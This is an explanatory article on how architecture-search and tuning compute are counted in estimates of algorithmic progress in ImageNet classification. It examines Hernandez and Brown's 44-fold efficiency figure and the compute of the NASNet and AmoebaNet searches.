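# Search and tuning compute in estimates of algorithmic progress in image classification

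## Training compute, algorithmic efficiency and the cost of search

Image classification is the task of assigning a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. Since about 2012, researchers have tracked progress mainly on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Most papers use an ImageNet benchmark with 1,000 categories and about 1.28 million training images, and score models on images not used in training. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the model ranks the correct category first, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct category is among its five highest-ranked guesses. AlexNet, which set off the current wave of interest in neural networks in 2012, had a top-1 accuracy of around 63% and a top-5 accuracy of 83.0% in its original paper.

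Later models do much better, partly because of larger training runs on more images and partly because of better algorithms, which here include network designs, training methods and anything else that improves accuracy for the same amount of computation. Several groups have tried to estimate how much each contributed. This is difficult when an automated search found the better algorithm, because the search itself uses computation, often far more than the training run that benefits from it.

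### How researchers count training compute

The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of the kind that makes up almost all of a neural network's work. Training repeats a short cycle. In the forward pass the network turns an image into a guess. In the backward pass the training program calculates how much each of the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) contributed to the error, and it then shifts the weights a little to reduce that error. One trip through the whole training set is an epoch, and image classifiers commonly train for dozens of epochs. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research organisation that keeps a database of AI systems, gives the usual formula:

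training compute ≈ FLOP per forward pass × 3 × images per epoch × epochs

The factor of three covers one forward pass and a backward pass that takes about twice as much computation. In the backward pass, each layer computes the correction to its own weights and the error signal for the layer below, and each of these takes about as much computation as the layer's forward pass. The first layer needs no error signal because there is no layer below it, so the multiplier is too high for a network that does most of its computation in that layer. Epoch AI treats the formula as a heuristic that has proved reasonable in practice.

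For AlexNet, Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, give 0.77 billion operations per image and 90 epochs of 1.28 million images. Then 0.77 × 10⁹ × 3 × 1.28 × 10⁶ × 90 comes to about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. (Readers who go back to their appendix will find the column headed "teraflop/s-days" and a formula without the three. The printed value for AlexNet, 266.1, only works with the three included and in units of 10¹⁵ FLOP. Every row has the same slip, so comparisons between models survive it.)

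Other counts for the same network are higher. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis of the compute behind well-known AI results, reports 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations. Most of the gap comes from a difference in counting convention. Nearly all of a neural network's computation consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total, which some papers count as one operation and others as two. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which sets out the rules for the organisation's database, counts two, to match how chip makers quote speeds. A ratio between two models is meaningful only if both counts follow the same convention.

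When a paper gives too little detail to count operations, researchers estimate training compute by multiplying the time the chips ran by their peak speed and by the fraction of that speed the program probably reached. AlexNet trained on two graphics processors (GPUs) for five to six days, or about 11 GPU-days. Assuming 33% utilisation of a peak speed of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP per second, OpenAI estimated 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, close to its direct count. A figure in GPU-days alone is much less informative, because the typical processor for 2021 in Epoch AI's table is about forty times as fast as the one for 2012.

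OpenAI aimed for its estimates of training compute to be right within a factor of two or three, which is a fair guide to the precision of such estimates generally. By default, these estimates cover only final-run compute, the compute used in the run that produced the reported model. "Training compute" without qualification nearly always means final-run compute.

### Efficiency, effective compute and shares of progress

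Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less final-run compute a newer method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Hernandez and Brown, then both at OpenAI, set that level at 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, the accuracy they measured for a re-implemented AlexNet. This has since served as "AlexNet-level accuracy". By 2019, the best network they tested reached it with 44 times less compute than AlexNet. OpenAI compared this to adjusting money for inflation in its summary of the work, except that a unit of compute achieves more over time, while a dollar buys less.

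Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Hernandez and Brown multiplied a 300,000-fold rise in the compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by the 25-fold efficiency gain they had measured up to 2018, which gave a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They call this part of their paper more speculative than the rest, and the caution is justified because the 300,000-fold rise compares AlexNet with a program that plays Go, while the 25-fold gain comes from rather small image classifiers.

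They define the term by asking how much compute it would have taken to scale up the models of 2012 until they matched those of 2018. Scaling up allows more compute, more parameters, more data and "some tuning, but nothing more clever than that". The definition therefore includes a modest amount of tuning in compute, but they do not say how much tuning would count as cleverness.

A progress decomposition divides the gain in accuracy into shares for compute, data and algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) fits a curve that predicts a model's top-1 accuracy from the FLOP used in training, the number of training images and the year. The year stands in for the quality of the algorithm, which no one can measure directly, so any accuracy later models gain beyond what their compute and data predict is counted as algorithmic progress.

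The contributions to the gain overlap, so the share credited to each depends on the order in which they are added. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old model scores 60%. Ten times the compute would raise its score to 70%, a better design alone would raise it to 72%, and both together would raise it to 76%. Adding compute first attributes 10 points to compute and 6 to the design, while adding the design first attributes 12 to the design and only 4 to compute. Erdil and Besiroglu average over all possible orders, a method from game theory called the Shapley value. Here it would give 7 points to compute and 9 to the design.

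Both methods treat algorithmic progress as a residual. With a fixed accuracy target, anything that reduces the compute used in the final training run counts as an algorithmic gain. When a curve is fitted, any performance gain that the recorded compute and data don't predict also counts. The size of the residual therefore depends on which compute the estimate includes.

### Architecture search and hyperparameter tuning

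A researcher designing a network by hand decides how many layers it should have, what each should do and how they should connect. Architecture search automates these decisions by training many candidate networks and keeping the best design. *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) describes such procedures in terms of a search space, a search strategy and a performance estimation strategy. The search space is the set of possible designs. The search strategy picks a candidate from this set, the performance estimation strategy estimates its accuracy, and the search strategy uses that estimate to pick the next candidate.

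Estimating how well candidates perform takes nearly all of the compute in a search. Elsken and colleagues note that the simplest method is to train each candidate in the ordinary way and test it on held-out images. This quickly limits how many candidates can be tried, so researchers have looked for shortcuts. One is the proxy task, which ranks candidates using a smaller dataset, a smaller model or a shorter training run, in the hope that the ranking will carry over to the real task. A later survey with the same main title, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), also covers extrapolation from the early part of a candidate's learning curve, and "one-shot" methods, which merge the choice of candidates with the estimation of their performance. Because of these shortcuts, the number of candidates is a poor guide to how much compute a search used.

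Researchers have searched for scaling rules and augmentation policies as well as whole architectures. A scaling rule specifies how to enlarge a network when more compute is available, and an augmentation policy specifies how to crop, rotate or recolour the training images to make them more varied. In each case, the compute used on candidates is search compute.

Hyperparameter tuning is more mundane and much more common. A hyperparameter is a setting that the developer fixes before training starts, such as the number of epochs or the learning rate, which governs how far the weights move at each step. Good values are rarely obvious in advance, so developers make trial runs, and the compute of those trials is tuning compute. Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, put the cost of a machine-learning result in one line:

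Cost(R) ∝ E × D × H

Here E is the compute needed to process one example, D the size of the training set and H the number of hyperparameter experiments. The formula is a simplification, as they say, because it leaves out the number of epochs and assumes that every trial uses the same compute. It still shows what is missing from a count of the final run's compute, which includes E, D and the number of epochs but in effect sets H to one. If a team ran a hundred full-size trials, the final run accounts for about 1% of the compute it used.

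Schwartz and colleagues discuss architecture search and tuning together because both increase the number of experiments, H, and the two are hard to separate. One of their examples is a DeepMind study that evaluated 1,500 hyperparameter settings for a language model while keeping its architecture fixed. They add that authors often underreport the number of experiments, and that the gains seem to grow only with the logarithm of that number, so each further improvement of the same size requires multiplying the number of trials. Development compute consists of search compute, tuning compute and the compute used for failed or exploratory runs that are never reported in a paper.

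### Where the cost of a search could go

OpenAI's estimate for one early architecture search included all 12,800 candidate networks and came to about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, some 4,000 times its figure for AlexNet. An uncertainty of a factor of two or three in the counting is far too small to account for that difference.

Hernandez and Brown list among their limitations that they measure the compute for the final training run of an optimised model, not for its whole development, and that architecture search widens the gap between the two. They also note that some algorithmic improvements make training less sensitive to its settings. This saves trial runs that a final-run count leaves out, so the omission does not always favour the newer method. They thought a quantitative analysis of both effects would be very informative but left it outside their paper.

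Even within one line of work, the two series do not measure the same kind of compute. OpenAI's series on large training runs includes a search with every candidate counted, while the efficiency series that Hernandez and Brown multiplied it by includes only final runs. The 300,000-fold figure does not depend on the search entry, because it compares AlexNet with AlphaGo Zero, and neither is a search.

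An estimator who meets a model that came out of a search can do one of five things:

- Ignore the cost, count the final run alone and credit the whole gain to algorithms, as Hernandez and Brown do.
- Count the search as training compute, so that every candidate adds to the model's total, as OpenAI did in its tally.
- Drop searched models from the data, which is what Erdil and Besiroglu chose on the ground that such models probably scale differently from others.
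- Spread the cost over later uses, so that each training run that reuses the design carries a small part of the search that found it (amortisation).
- Treat the cost as an input to research, next to researchers' time and failed experiments, and keep it out of the compute of any particular model.

Whether an estimate counts search compute changes how much of the progress appears to come from ideas and how much from spending. Suppose a network needs half the final-run compute of its best hand-designed rival, but the search that found it used a thousand times as much compute as either final run. An estimate that counts only final runs would show a doubling of algorithmic efficiency. One that includes the search would make the network look like the product of an unusually large budget. Both descriptions are accurate, but they support different forecasts. If the gains come from ideas, they could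 continue while budgets stay flat, and a small laboratory might produce the next one. If they come from search compute, they should slow when the growth of compute slows, and they should come mostly from organisations that can pay for thousands of trial runs.

Regulators also have to decide which compute to count, since some laws now apply above a threshold of training compute. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue for counting everything a developer spends to produce the final system, except for the compute used to create existing resources that are openly available for free and work done only to reduce risks to society.

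A more basic obstacle for older image classifiers is that papers seldom reported how much compute their searches and trials used. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* argues for reporting this routinely, partly because it would help outsiders judge how much of the improvement has come from scale rather than new algorithms.

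## The 44-fold estimate by Hernandez and Brown

Hernandez and Brown's estimate is the easiest to follow because it involves no fitted curve and no division of accuracy into shares. Only one of the networks it uses came from an architecture search, so removing that network shows how much of the 44-fold gain depends on it.

### How the measurement works

Hernandez and Brown trained open-source re-implementations of the networks from scratch rather than relying on the training runs in the original papers. Most of these were example models distributed with PyTorch, a widely used programming library for neural networks. For each network, they counted compute only up to the epoch in which it matched or beat the AlexNet they had trained themselves. For the most efficient network, they counted only the first four epochs.

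Hernandez and Brown used nearly the same settings for every network. They trained with batches of 256 images and the learning rates suggested in PyTorch's examples, which start at 0.1 for most networks and at 0.01 for two older designs, GoogLeNet and VGG. They checked these defaults only on ResNet-18, by varying the starting rate and the total drop in the rate during training, and the defaults did best. Their totals leave out the compute used for this small tuning sweep.

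EfficientNet-B0 is the smallest of a family of networks that Mingxing Tan and Quoc Le of Google published in 2019, and its design came from an architecture search. Hernandez and Brown did not train it themselves. Tan sent them the relevant points from its learning curves and reran the training after cutting the warm-up from five epochs to one. The warm-up is the opening phase, in which the learning rate climbs to its full value. The network reached AlexNet's accuracy in four epochs, before the original warm-up would have ended.

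### The record sequence

Two of the sixteen networks, VGG-11 and Wide ResNet-50, needed more compute than AlexNet. Others, such as ResNet-50, needed less than AlexNet but more than a network that already existed. Only networks that set a new low when they appeared count towards the trend:

| Network | Date | Epochs to reach target | Operations per image (billions) | Total (10¹⁵ FLOP) | Gain over AlexNet |
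|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 266 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 61 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 24 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 13 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 11 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 6.0 | 44 |

The dates come from OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), a public tracker where outsiders could submit new records. The tracker's figure for AlexNet, 3.1 teraflop/s-days, also confirms that the totals in the paper's mislabelled appendix are in units of 10¹⁵ FLOP. A teraflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁶ operations, so AlexNet's total of 266 × 10¹⁵ comes to 3.1 teraflop/s-days.

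Networks reached the target with less compute by training for fewer epochs or by using fewer operations per image. GoogLeNet uses 2.6 times as many operations per image as AlexNet but needs only 8 epochs instead of 90. The ShuffleNets, small networks meant for mobile devices, need more epochs than GoogLeNet but use less than a fifth of AlexNet's operations per image.

A 44-fold gain is 5.46 doublings, and AlexNet and EfficientNet-B0 are 84 months apart, which gives a doubling about every 15.4 months. Hernandez and Brown report 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law would have made the same training 11 times cheaper.

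### Taking out the searched network

EfficientNet-B0 needed 1.8 times less compute than ShuffleNet v2, the best of the hand-designed networks. Because successive gains multiply, the natural way to express a share is in logarithms:

ln 1.8 / ln 44 = 0.59 / 3.78 ≈ 0.16

The searched network therefore accounts for about 16% of the gain, and hand-designed networks for the rest. Without it, the sequence ends with ShuffleNet v2, which came 73 months after AlexNet and was 25 times as efficient. That is 4.64 doublings, or one every 15.7 months, compared with 15.4 months when EfficientNet is included. A stricter calculation extends the window to May 2019 and assumes that no hand-designed network would have set a record in those last eleven months, but this raises the doubling time only to 18 months.

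The factor of 1.8 is sensitive to the number of epochs EfficientNet-B0 needs. The model uses 2.8 times as many operations per image as ShuffleNet v2, so its whole advantage comes from needing 4 epochs instead of 20. The study counts in whole epochs. If EfficientNet-B0 had needed one more, the factor would have fallen from 1.8 to 1.4 and the headline figure from 44 to 36. At a little over seven epochs, the advantage would have disappeared.

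The 1.8 figure also doesn't measure the effect of the search alone, since the two networks differed in training recipe as well as design. Hernandez and Brown credit the search largely because EfficientNet's designers did, and they warn that researchers have an incentive to stress what is new in their work. They ran few ablations (experiments that remove one feature at a time to measure its contribution).

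The subtraction is possible only because a good hand-designed network appeared shortly before EfficientNet. Hernandez and Brown also looked, more briefly, at a harder target, the 92.9% top-5 accuracy of ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from 2015. They compared only two networks, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B1, a slightly larger relative of B0 that reached the target in 71 epochs. They report a 10-fold gain and a doubling time of 17 months. The whole gain depends on a searched network, and the study has no hand-designed network from 2017 or 2018 at this accuracy to compare it with, so this is the result that leaving out search compute is most likely to distort.

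The 10-fold gain may also be slightly too high. OpenAI's tracker lists 17 teraflop/s-days for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for EfficientNet-B1, which would make the gain 23-fold. Most likely, the second number omits the factor of three for the forward and backward passes. Spread over 71 epochs, 0.75 teraflop/s-days is 0.71 billion operations per image. If that already included the factor of three, a forward pass would take 0.24 billion operations, less than the 0.39 billion for the smaller B0. Multiplying 0.75 by three makes the gain between seven- and eight-fold. Over the four years that Hernandez and Brown allow, this fits their 17-month doubling time better than a 10-fold gain does.

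### Sensitivity to tuning

The learning-rate schedule had a larger effect on the measurements than the searched network did. At first, many networks reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly epoch 31, just after the schedule cut the learning rate tenfold. Such a cut usually makes accuracy jump, so its timing largely determined the result. Hernandez and Brown then replaced the stepped cuts with a smooth decline for every network except AlexNet, which kept the schedule from its original paper. They found that this often raised measured efficiency by a factor of two to four without meaningfully changing final accuracy.

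The change is defensible as the removal of an artefact, because a network that could reach the target in 8 epochs should not need more than 30 just because the schedule first cuts the learning rate then. But AlexNet's learning rate was also cut after 30 and 60 epochs, and a smoother schedule might have shortened its run too. If so, part of the 44-fold gain comes from training the newer networks with a better recipe than the baseline.

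The estimate also depends on how long AlexNet's developers chose to train it. The re-implementation had reached 78.8% by epoch 62, two epochs after the second learning-rate cut, and the remaining 28 epochs added only 0.3 percentage points. If AlexNet's developers had stopped at epoch 62, the target would have been 78.8%, and Hernandez and Brown calculate that the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. The doubling time would then be about 17 months. Hernandez and Brown mention this as a limitation and see no way to avoid it without making the measure much harder to explain.

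Other choices make 44 too low. AlexNet's developers tuned it for the accuracy it reached, whereas the developers of later networks tuned for a much higher final accuracy and had no reason to make their networks pass 79.1% quickly. Tuning the newer networks for early learning could only widen the gap. Hernandez and Brown also believe that their AlexNet started from better initial weights than the original, which would make the baseline look more efficient than it was. Since there are errors in both directions, an overall error of a factor of two either way would not be surprising, and EfficientNet's 1.8 is smaller than that.

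### Development cost and the rules of the tracker

Hernandez and Brown list the omission of development compute as their third limitation. Architecture search raises this compute, and easier training lowers it. In their own experiments, they tried several times to train a ShuffleNet without batch normalisation, a technique that keeps the numbers passing through a network within a steady range, and could not get it to learn at all. They suspected that it would have needed very careful initial settings. A developer would have had to find those settings by trial, and a count of final runs leaves out the compute that batch normalisation avoids by making those trials unnecessary.

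Suppose, hypothetically, that AlexNet's developers needed 20 full-length trials to find good settings and ShuffleNet v2's needed five. If each trial used as much compute as a final run, the 25-fold gain in final-run compute would become a 100-fold gain in total compute. Search compute could instead reduce the gain. A search that used as much compute as 43 of EfficientNet-B0's four-epoch runs would cancel the entire 44-fold gain if it were counted against a single use of the model. The early search in OpenAI's tally of large training runs tried 12,800 candidates, although on smaller images. Hernandez and Brown do not quantify either effect, so their study does not show which is larger for the period as a whole.

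The rules for OpenAI's tracker allow entrants to use the results of at least one kind of search. Entrants may train only on ImageNet, with no other images and no human captions, but the rules include the line "Automated augmentation is ok." An entrant could therefore use an augmentation policy found by a machine search, and nothing in the rules requires the entrant to count the compute used to find it. The line appears among restrictions on data, so its purpose was probably to make clear that altered copies of ImageNet pictures do not count as outside data.

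The rules do not mention architecture search. OpenAI asks entrants to show their compute calculations and refers them to worked examples in the appendices of the efficiency paper and in the methods section of its earlier analysis of large training runs. The appendices count only EfficientNet's final run, while the methods section counts every candidate in a search, and an entrant could have followed either. The question did not arise in practice, because the tracker last changed on 1 June 2020, seven weeks after OpenAI created it, and contains only the original image-classification records.

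### Effective compute and counting a search twice

Hernandez and Brown estimated a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute by multiplying a 300,000-fold rise in compute by ShuffleNet v2's 25-fold efficiency gain. They did not use the 44-fold gain of EfficientNet, the one network found through search, because their compute series ended in 2018 and EfficientNet appeared in 2019. Using it would have given a 13.2-million-fold rise.

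Multiplying the two trends can count the same search twice. For example, OpenAI's tally includes an architecture search that used about 4,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. That search did not produce EfficientNet-B0, but if it had, and if the compute series had ended with it, multiplying the trends would give 4,000 × 44, or 176,000. A factor of 1.8 in the 44 is the improvement from the search, so the product would count the search both as extra compute and as a better algorithm. Removing the second count leaves 4,000 × 25, or 100,000.

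Double counting of this kind occurs only if the endpoint of the compute series includes the compute used in a search and the efficiency series includes the network that search produced. The 7.5-million figure meets neither condition, since its compute series ends with AlphaGo Zero and its efficiency series ends with a hand-designed network. The risk would grow if someone extended both series past 2018, since OpenAI listed architecture search among the methods that let a single experiment use more compute.

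Hernandez and Brown's definition of effective compute treats "some tuning" as part of scaling up, so gains that a little tuning could have found count as compute. The smoother learning-rate schedule looks like one of these gains. If ShuffleNet v2 gained two- to four-fold from it, as many networks did, counting that gain as compute would lower the network's factor from 25 to between 6 and 12, and the product from 7.5 million to between 1.9 and 3.8 million. The argument against this correction is that the old schedule hid efficiency the network really had, and the definition is too loose to settle the question.

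Hernandez and Brown think the factor of 25 is more likely too low than too high. They point to faster gains in other tasks, including a 61-fold gain in machine translation over three years. They also argue that the greatest savings come before a capability is first reached. They suggest that scaling up an earlier game-playing system until it played Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. Savings of this sort are not observed because no one runs the older system at that scale.

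### What later work makes of the figure

Much of the later criticism concerns the choice of target. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that an old network can reach an easy target by using more compute, but may be unable to reach a hard one at any realistic budget. Algorithms therefore seem to improve faster when the target is harder. Using their own fitted curve, they calculated that the compute needed halved every 7.7 months for 60% top-1 accuracy, every 6.7 months for 80%, and every 0.67 months for 88%. Hernandez and Brown had the same concern, but were reassured by nearly equal doubling times of 16 and 17 months at their two targets. The findings are compatible because both of those targets lie in the range where Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate hardly changes.

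They give the easy target as one reason why their own estimate, a halving every nine months, is faster. They also argue that re-implemented models benefit from years of better software, including faster libraries for running networks on GPUs, so comparing them misses part of the progress. This second reason seems weaker, because a faster library performs the same operations in less time and the operation count stays the same. Software can affect the count only if it changes how the network learns, as better initial weights would.

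Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, question whether a single efficiency factor holds across very different amounts of compute. They compared two language model designs, the transformer, which current systems use, and the older LSTM. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Hernandez and Brown measured their 25-fold gain on runs of about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and applied it to runs hundreds of thousands of times larger. If image classifiers behave like these language models, the factor would be different for the larger runs.

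When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from separate improvements, they got a factor of 21.7, but a model with all of the improvements together gained only a factor of 7.9. Hernandez and Brown had cautioned that gains may combine in ways that are hard to predict. The search's 1.8-fold gain is measured against one hand-designed network, and the same search might have produced more or less from a different starting point.

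*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, disputes the idea that 25 is too low. It suggests that algorithms may improve faster at reducing the compute needed for existing capabilities than at creating new ones. Hernandez and Brown believe the reverse. If *GATE*'s conjecture is right, a factor measured on a target that AlexNet had already reached overstates the gain for the largest runs, and the 7.5-million figure applies the factor to those runs. Neither side has direct evidence, because no one has paid to scale an old method up to the level the comparison needs.

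Researchers have continued to use the numbers despite these doubts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites the 300,000-fold and 44-fold figures as evidence that compute and algorithms both drive progress. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues adopted the idea of effective compute for language models but estimated it with a fitted curve. They found that required compute halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

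The fixed-target method has been harder to reuse. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares recent models with earlier ones of equal capability and finds yearly compute reductions from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. It describes this result as quite unreliable because there are so few data. Hernandez and Brown's doubling time, which is based on six records in seven years, corresponds to a yearly reduction of about 1.7-fold.

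## NASNet and the first large architecture searches

The search behind EfficientNet-B0 belongs to a line of work that Google researchers began in 2016. Three of the early large searches in that line produced a network for small images, then NASNet, then AmoebaNet. The developers published how many candidate networks they trained, on how many chips and for how long, so we can check how much compute the searches used and how later data recorded it.

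All three searches trained their candidates on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes. CIFAR-10 was a convenient proxy task because training on it takes far less compute than training on ImageNet.

### How the searches worked

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, described a network's design as a list of choices. For each layer, the list gives the height and width of the filters (small grids of weights that slide across the image), the number of filters and, in some experiments, how far a filter moves at each step. A second, much smaller neural network, the controller, produces these lists one choice at a time. The search repeats four steps:

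1. The controller samples a design, and a program builds the corresponding "child" network.
2. The child trains for 50 epochs on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images.
3. The program tests the child on 5,000 other images, takes its best accuracy over the last five epochs and cubes it. The result is the child's reward, R.
4. The program adjusts the controller's weights, θ, so that designs with above-average rewards become more likely.

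The adjustment in the last step is proportional to

(1/m) Σₖ Σₜ ∇θ log P(aₜ | earlier choices) × (Rₖ − b)

where m is the number of children in the batch, aₜ is the t-th choice in a child's design, Rₖ is the reward of the k-th child and b is a moving average of past rewards. The gradient term gives the change in θ that would make a choice more likely. When a child does better than average, the controller becomes more likely to repeat each of its choices, and when a child does worse, less likely. Cubing the accuracy widens the gaps between good candidates, so that 93% and 94% become rewards of 0.80 and 0.83. The formula needs only the child's final accuracy, but the only way to get that accuracy is to train the child, and this is where the compute goes.

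One hundred copies of the controller each trained eight candidate networks at a time, using 800 GPUs in total. The candidates began with six layers, and Zoph and Le added two more after every 1,600 samples. After 12,800 candidates, they took the best design and ran a small sweep over the learning rate and three other settings, which added tuning compute to the search compute. Their largest network roughly matched the best hand-designed networks on a small benchmark. It misclassified 3.65% of the test images, compared with 3.74% for an earlier hand-designed network of a similar type and 3.46% for a newer hand-designed network in their own comparison.

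Searching on ImageNet would have taken too much compute, so Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) looked for a design that would transfer from small images to large ones. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, they changed the controller's task to designing two small building blocks, or cells. The normal cell keeps the image at the same size, and the reduction cell halves its height and width. Each cell contains five units. For each unit, the controller picks two inputs, an operation to apply to each input (from a list of 13 that includes 3×3 convolution) and a way to combine the results. Humans still decide how many cells to stack and how many filters to use.

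The child networks in this search were small stacks of cells, each trained for 20 epochs. After training 20,000 of them, the team trained the best 250 to convergence on CIFAR-10 and chose the best one. They then built a large ImageNet model, NASNet-A, by stacking more copies of its cells with more filters, and trained it from scratch.

AmoebaNet, which first appeared in 2018, came from the same set of possible cells as NASNet. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2019) replaced NASNet's controller with an evolving population of 100 designs, all random at the start. In each cycle, the search drew 25 designs at random, copied the most accurate one and made a small random change to the copy, such as swapping one operation for another. It then trained the copy for 25 epochs, added it to the population and removed the oldest design. Removing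 the oldest design instead of the worst kept designs that had scored well by luck from staying in the population indefinitely, because a design could last only through copies that also scored well when trained from scratch. The search stopped after 20,000 models.

### GPU-days, GPU-hours and FLOP

| Search | Candidates | Epochs each | GPUs | Days | GPU-days | Rough total (10²⁰ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
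| Zoph and Le | 12,800 | 50 | 800 K40 | 28 | 22,400 | 27 |
| NASNet | 20,000 | 20 | 500 or 450 P100 | 4 | 2,000 or 1,800 | 5 |
| AmoebaNet | 20,000 | 25 | 450 K40 | about 7 | 3,150 | 4 |

The last column is converted from chip time. It assumes, as OpenAI did, that the chips ran at 33% of their peak speed. The peak is about 4.2 trillion operations per second for the K40 and roughly 9.5 trillion for the newer P100.

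The NASNet paper reports search compute in the wrong unit. A footnote gives 800 GPUs over 28 days as 22,400 GPU-hours and 500 GPUs over 4 days as 2,000 GPU-hours. Those totals are in GPU-days, equal to 537,600 and 48,000 GPU-hours, so anyone who copies the footnote understates the compute of both searches by a factor of 24.

Later papers that compare search compute usually list 1,800 GPU-days for NASNet. This matches the NASNet paper's appendix, according to which 450 networks trained at a time on 450 GPUs, over four days. The main text gives a pool of 500 GPUs, which would make the total 2,000 GPU-days. The 10% difference doesn't matter for any estimate of progress.

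The speedup of NASNet's search over the earlier one depends on the unit. Zoph and colleagues describe their search as about seven times as fast, because it took 4 days instead of 28. The earlier search used 11 times as many GPU-days but only about five times as many FLOP, because NASNet's search ran on faster chips. AmoebaNet's search used over one and a half times as many GPU-days as NASNet's but probably no more FLOP, because it ran on the older, slower chip.

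The compute used by the 2016 search is also uncertain, though it is often cited. The 28-day duration comes from the NASNet paper, two of whose authors had run the earlier search, and OpenAI used the same number. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* gives two weeks, which would halve the chip-time estimate to about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. OpenAI also counted operations directly and got 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, assuming that a child network needs 10 billion multiply-adds to process one image.

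That assumption looks high. The best design that Zoph and Le found without pooling or longer filter steps had 4.2 million weights. Such a network applies nearly every weight once at each of the 32 × 32 image positions, which gives about 4.3 billion multiply-adds. Many of the child networks also had fewer layers. If 4.3 billion were typical, the total would fall to about 8 × 10²⁰. But OpenAI says it confirmed most of its estimates with the researchers involved. A range of 10²¹ to 3 × 10²¹ seems fair, and search compute would be large anywhere in it.

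A bigger question is which runs to count as part of the search. The NASNet paper presents three networks, NASNet-A, B and C, from what it calls "the best three searches", and B and C came from slightly different sets of possible cells. The 2,000 GPU-day figure covers one search, so the whole project must have used several times as much. It is also unclear whether the figure includes training the 250 finalists to convergence. If that took 600 epochs each, as it did for AmoebaNet's finalists, it would add 150,000 training epochs to the main search's 400,000.

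The gap is even wider for AmoebaNet. The table lists 3,150 GPU-days, which is the compute for one run on 450 GPUs for a week. Real and colleagues ran evolution, the controller and random sampling five times each to compare them, using 47,250 GPU-days in total. They chose AmoebaNet-A from the five evolution runs, which together used 15,750 GPU-days. They had also tried five settings for evolution and eight for the controller beforehand.

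The smallest of these numbers is the compute needed to repeat the search, and the largest is the compute the team used in total. Most of the difference went into learning which search method works better, so it is hard to count as part of AmoebaNet's training, even if the search itself is counted.

### What the searched networks gained

NASNet-A reached 82.7% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 81.5% for the best published hand-designed network, a Dual Path Network. The NASNet paper's abstract reports that NASNet-A used 9 billion fewer operations per image, a reduction of 28%. But the paper's results table lists 23.8 billion multiply-adds for NASNet-A and 32.0 billion for the Dual Path Network, a reduction of 8.2 billion, or 26%.

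The choice of baseline affects the result more than this small discrepancy. SENet, a hand-designed network that was still unpublished, had also reached 82.7%, with 42.3 billion multiply-adds. Compared with SENet, the search gained no accuracy but cut the operations per image by 44%. An estimate with a fixed accuracy target would show a 1.8-fold efficiency gain if both networks trained for the same number of epochs.

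The gain was larger for small networks designed for phones. A small NASNet-A reached 74.0% accuracy with 564 million multiply-adds, while MobileNet and ShuffleNet reached 70.6% and 70.9% with a similar number.

Some of the improvement came from ScheduledDropPath, a training method that the NASNet team introduced, rather than from the search. It switches off random paths through the network with a probability that rises during training. The team found that it improved results significantly, and Real and colleagues, who also used it, put its effect at about 0.3 points of top-1 accuracy on ImageNet. That would leave at most 0.9 of the 1.2 points for the cells. Random sampling from the same set of cells did only somewhat worse than the controller.

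AmoebaNet-A shows how easily gains from architecture search can be confused with gains from a larger compute budget. It scored 82.8% with 23.1 billion multiply-adds, 0.1 points higher than NASNet-A at about the same size. Real and colleagues then enlarged the network until they ran out of memory, reaching a record 83.9% with 104 billion. Of the record's 1.2-point lead over NASNet-A, 1.1 points came from using 4.5 times as many multiply-adds. A decomposition that counts final-run compute would handle this enlargement correctly but would omit the search compute.

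The ratio of that missing compute to the compute of a final run depends mostly on the size of the final model. One epoch of ImageNet training with the largest NASNet-A takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a search of 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP equals roughly 3,000 epochs, or 15 to 30 final runs if each lasted 100 to 200 epochs. For the small NASNet-A, the search would equal more than 600 runs even at 200 epochs each.

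### How compute data recorded the search

According to OpenAI's analysis of large training runs, architecture search was one of the methods that raised the limit on usable compute in 2016 and 2017, along with very large batches and the self-play training of AlphaGo Zero. Splitting one training run across more and more GPUs brings diminishing returns, because the chips must keep exchanging results. A search mostly avoids this problem, since each child network can train on its own GPU and return only its accuracy to the controller.

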